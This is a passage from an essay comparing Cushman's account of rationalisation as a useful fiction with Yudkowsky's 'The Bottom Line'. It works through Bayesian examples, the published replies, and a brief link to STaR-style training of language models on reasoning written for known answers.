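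Cushman argues that instincts, habits and social norms, rather than reasoning, guide much human behaviour, and that natural selection, reward and cultural evolution have shaped them to be useful. An infant who crawls up to a steep drop pulls back by instinct, without any belief about heights. If she then concludes that she pulled back because she believed heights were dangerous, she is wrong about her reason, but the belief she has gained is true. Cushman calls such conclusions a "useful fiction".

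Women in Fiji avoid certain seafood while pregnant or nursing because it is taboo. Most of the forbidden species are toxic and especially risky for infants, though the women do not know this in detail. A mother who explains her behaviour by supposing that the food is dangerous can draw conclusions that go beyond the taboo, such as that she should not feed it to a baby or to someone who is ill.

Many beliefs would explain any given action. Someone who jumps back from a snake could conclude that snakes bite or that they shoot crossbows. Cushman proposes that people roughly follow Bayes' rule, so that the explanation must also be plausible given everything else they believe:

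p(belief | action) ∝ p(action | belief) × p(belief)

This calculation has the same form as the one for the coat, but the action replaces the answer and the belief replaces the reasoning. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that a strange animal is dangerous, and she instinctively recoils from 90% of dangerous animals and 30% of harmless ones. If she recoils, she should raise her estimate to about 43%. But if she recoils from both kinds equally often, her reaction is no evidence of danger, and her estimate should stay at 20%.

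Habits are a harder case, since the experience that forms a habit should also inform a person's beliefs. Someone in the habit of flipping a switch when entering a room knows that it turns on the light. Cushman replies that people forget the facts but keep the habits, or never paid attention to the facts. A person may know that she distrusts a colleague but not remember why.

Cushman accepts that the argument fails for plain mistakes. If you want a cookie and believe the cookies are in the kitchen, but walk to the living room by mistake, you gain nothing by deciding they must be in the living room. The experiments with swapped faces and altered answers are similar, because a trick determined which position people defended. They show that people adopt invented reasons, as his theory requires, but not that doing so is useful.

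The journal published several replies alongside the article. In *The rationale of rationalization*, Veit, Dewhurst and colleagues (2020) broadly accept the idea of a useful fiction but find it unclear whether Cushman regards beliefs and desires as real or as part of the fiction. In *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, Stafford questions how well established the behaviour is.

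Other commentators doubted Cushman's account of the purpose of rationalisation. Some thought that people rationalise largely because it makes them more predictable, and so more attractive as partners. This would explain why people stick to their reasons without implying that the reasons are true. Others objected that a process that evolved because it was useful can still fail to be right on average, particularly in areas of life unlike those in which it evolved.

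### The conclusion at the bottom of the page

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Bottom Line* takes a much less favourable view of reasons that come after a conclusion. It describes two sealed boxes at an auction, one of which contains a diamond. Various signs give evidence about which box it is in, such as a blue stamp that is more common on boxes with diamonds. A "clever arguer" offers to argue for whichever owner pays more. The owner of box B pays more, so the arguer writes at the bottom of a page that box B contains the diamond, and then fills the space above with every sign that favours B.

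Once the arguer has written that last line, nothing the arguer adds above it can make it more likely to be true. Its connection with the diamond depends entirely on how the arguer chose it, and in this case the choice depended on the size of a payment. Someone who first lists all the signs and then estimates an 85% chance that the diamond is in box B would have reached a different conclusion if the signs had been different.

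Yudkowsky means this as a warning about one's own thinking. If your brakes squeal and, because repairs are expensive, you look for reasons not to fix them, your safety depends on the rule "Never repair anything expensive", however good your reasons sound. He warns against using this to dismiss other people's arguments, since someone with a motive to argue may still be right.

dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, points out that it is usually harder to argue convincingly for something false. If an arguer could make a convincing case for 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones, hearing such a case should raise a listener's confidence from 50% to 60%. This doesn't contradict Yudkowsky. The sentence at the bottom of the page is no more reliable than before, but a listener can learn something from how well the arguer managed to support it.

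The person doing the arguing can learn from this too, if she is willing to change her mind. *Against the Bottom Line* raises the case of someone who starts with a candidate conclusion and then explores the arguments. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay gives an example in which the right estimate is 45, but a person tentatively starts at 65, argues from there and ends at 55. The starting point biased the result, but the arguments still improved it. Yudkowsky's claim applies only when the conclusion can no longer change.

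### Whether the two positions conflict

In Cushman's account, explaining an action helps with later decisions rather than with the action itself. The woman who jumped back from the snake is no safer for having thought of a reason, but the reason helps her later when she has to decide whether to let a child play near a snake. STaR works the same way. Writing reasoning for a known answer cannot make that answer more accurate, so any benefit appears on other questions. Zelikman and colleagues measured accuracy on questions not in the training set.

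Both positions also depend on Yudkowsky's point that a conclusion is only as good as the process that produced it. Cushman relies on this when he argues that instincts and norms are worth learning from, and his cookie example shows what happens when the process is worthless. An answer key is useful because the people who wrote it usually knew the answers, while the arguer's conclusion depends only on which owner paid more.

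Yudkowsky's remark that arguments added afterwards "will not change anything either way" goes too far if we apply it to later decisions. Such arguments can't change whether the brakes needed repair, but a driver who persuades herself that squealing is harmless may ignore it in her next car or reassure a friend whose brakes are failing. The political experiments suggest that such effects are real, because people who defended a false answer moved further towards it. Depending on its quality, a rationalisation can therefore do more harm or more good than the original decision.

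The positions would conflict if someone used an invented reason as new support for the action it came from. The woman who recoiled has already raised her estimate of the danger from 20% to 43% because of her reaction. If she then argues that she was right to recoil because the animal is dangerous, and counts her reaction again as confirmation, the same calculation raises her estimate to 69%, even though she has learned nothing new.

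There is still disagreement about how often people's unexplained actions contain useful information. Cushman thinks they do often enough to make rationalisation useful on average. But natural selection favours survival over accuracy, so an instinct may lead people to treat many harmless things as dangerous, and the taboo in Fiji also covers some seafood that is safe. People often can't tell whether they acted from a sound instinct or from reluctance to pay a bill, and their explanations may sound equally good either way. Developers can check whether reasons built from an answer key are useful by testing the model on new questions. A driver can similarly check her new belief against a fact that played no part in her decision, such as whether a mechanic finds the brake pads worn.
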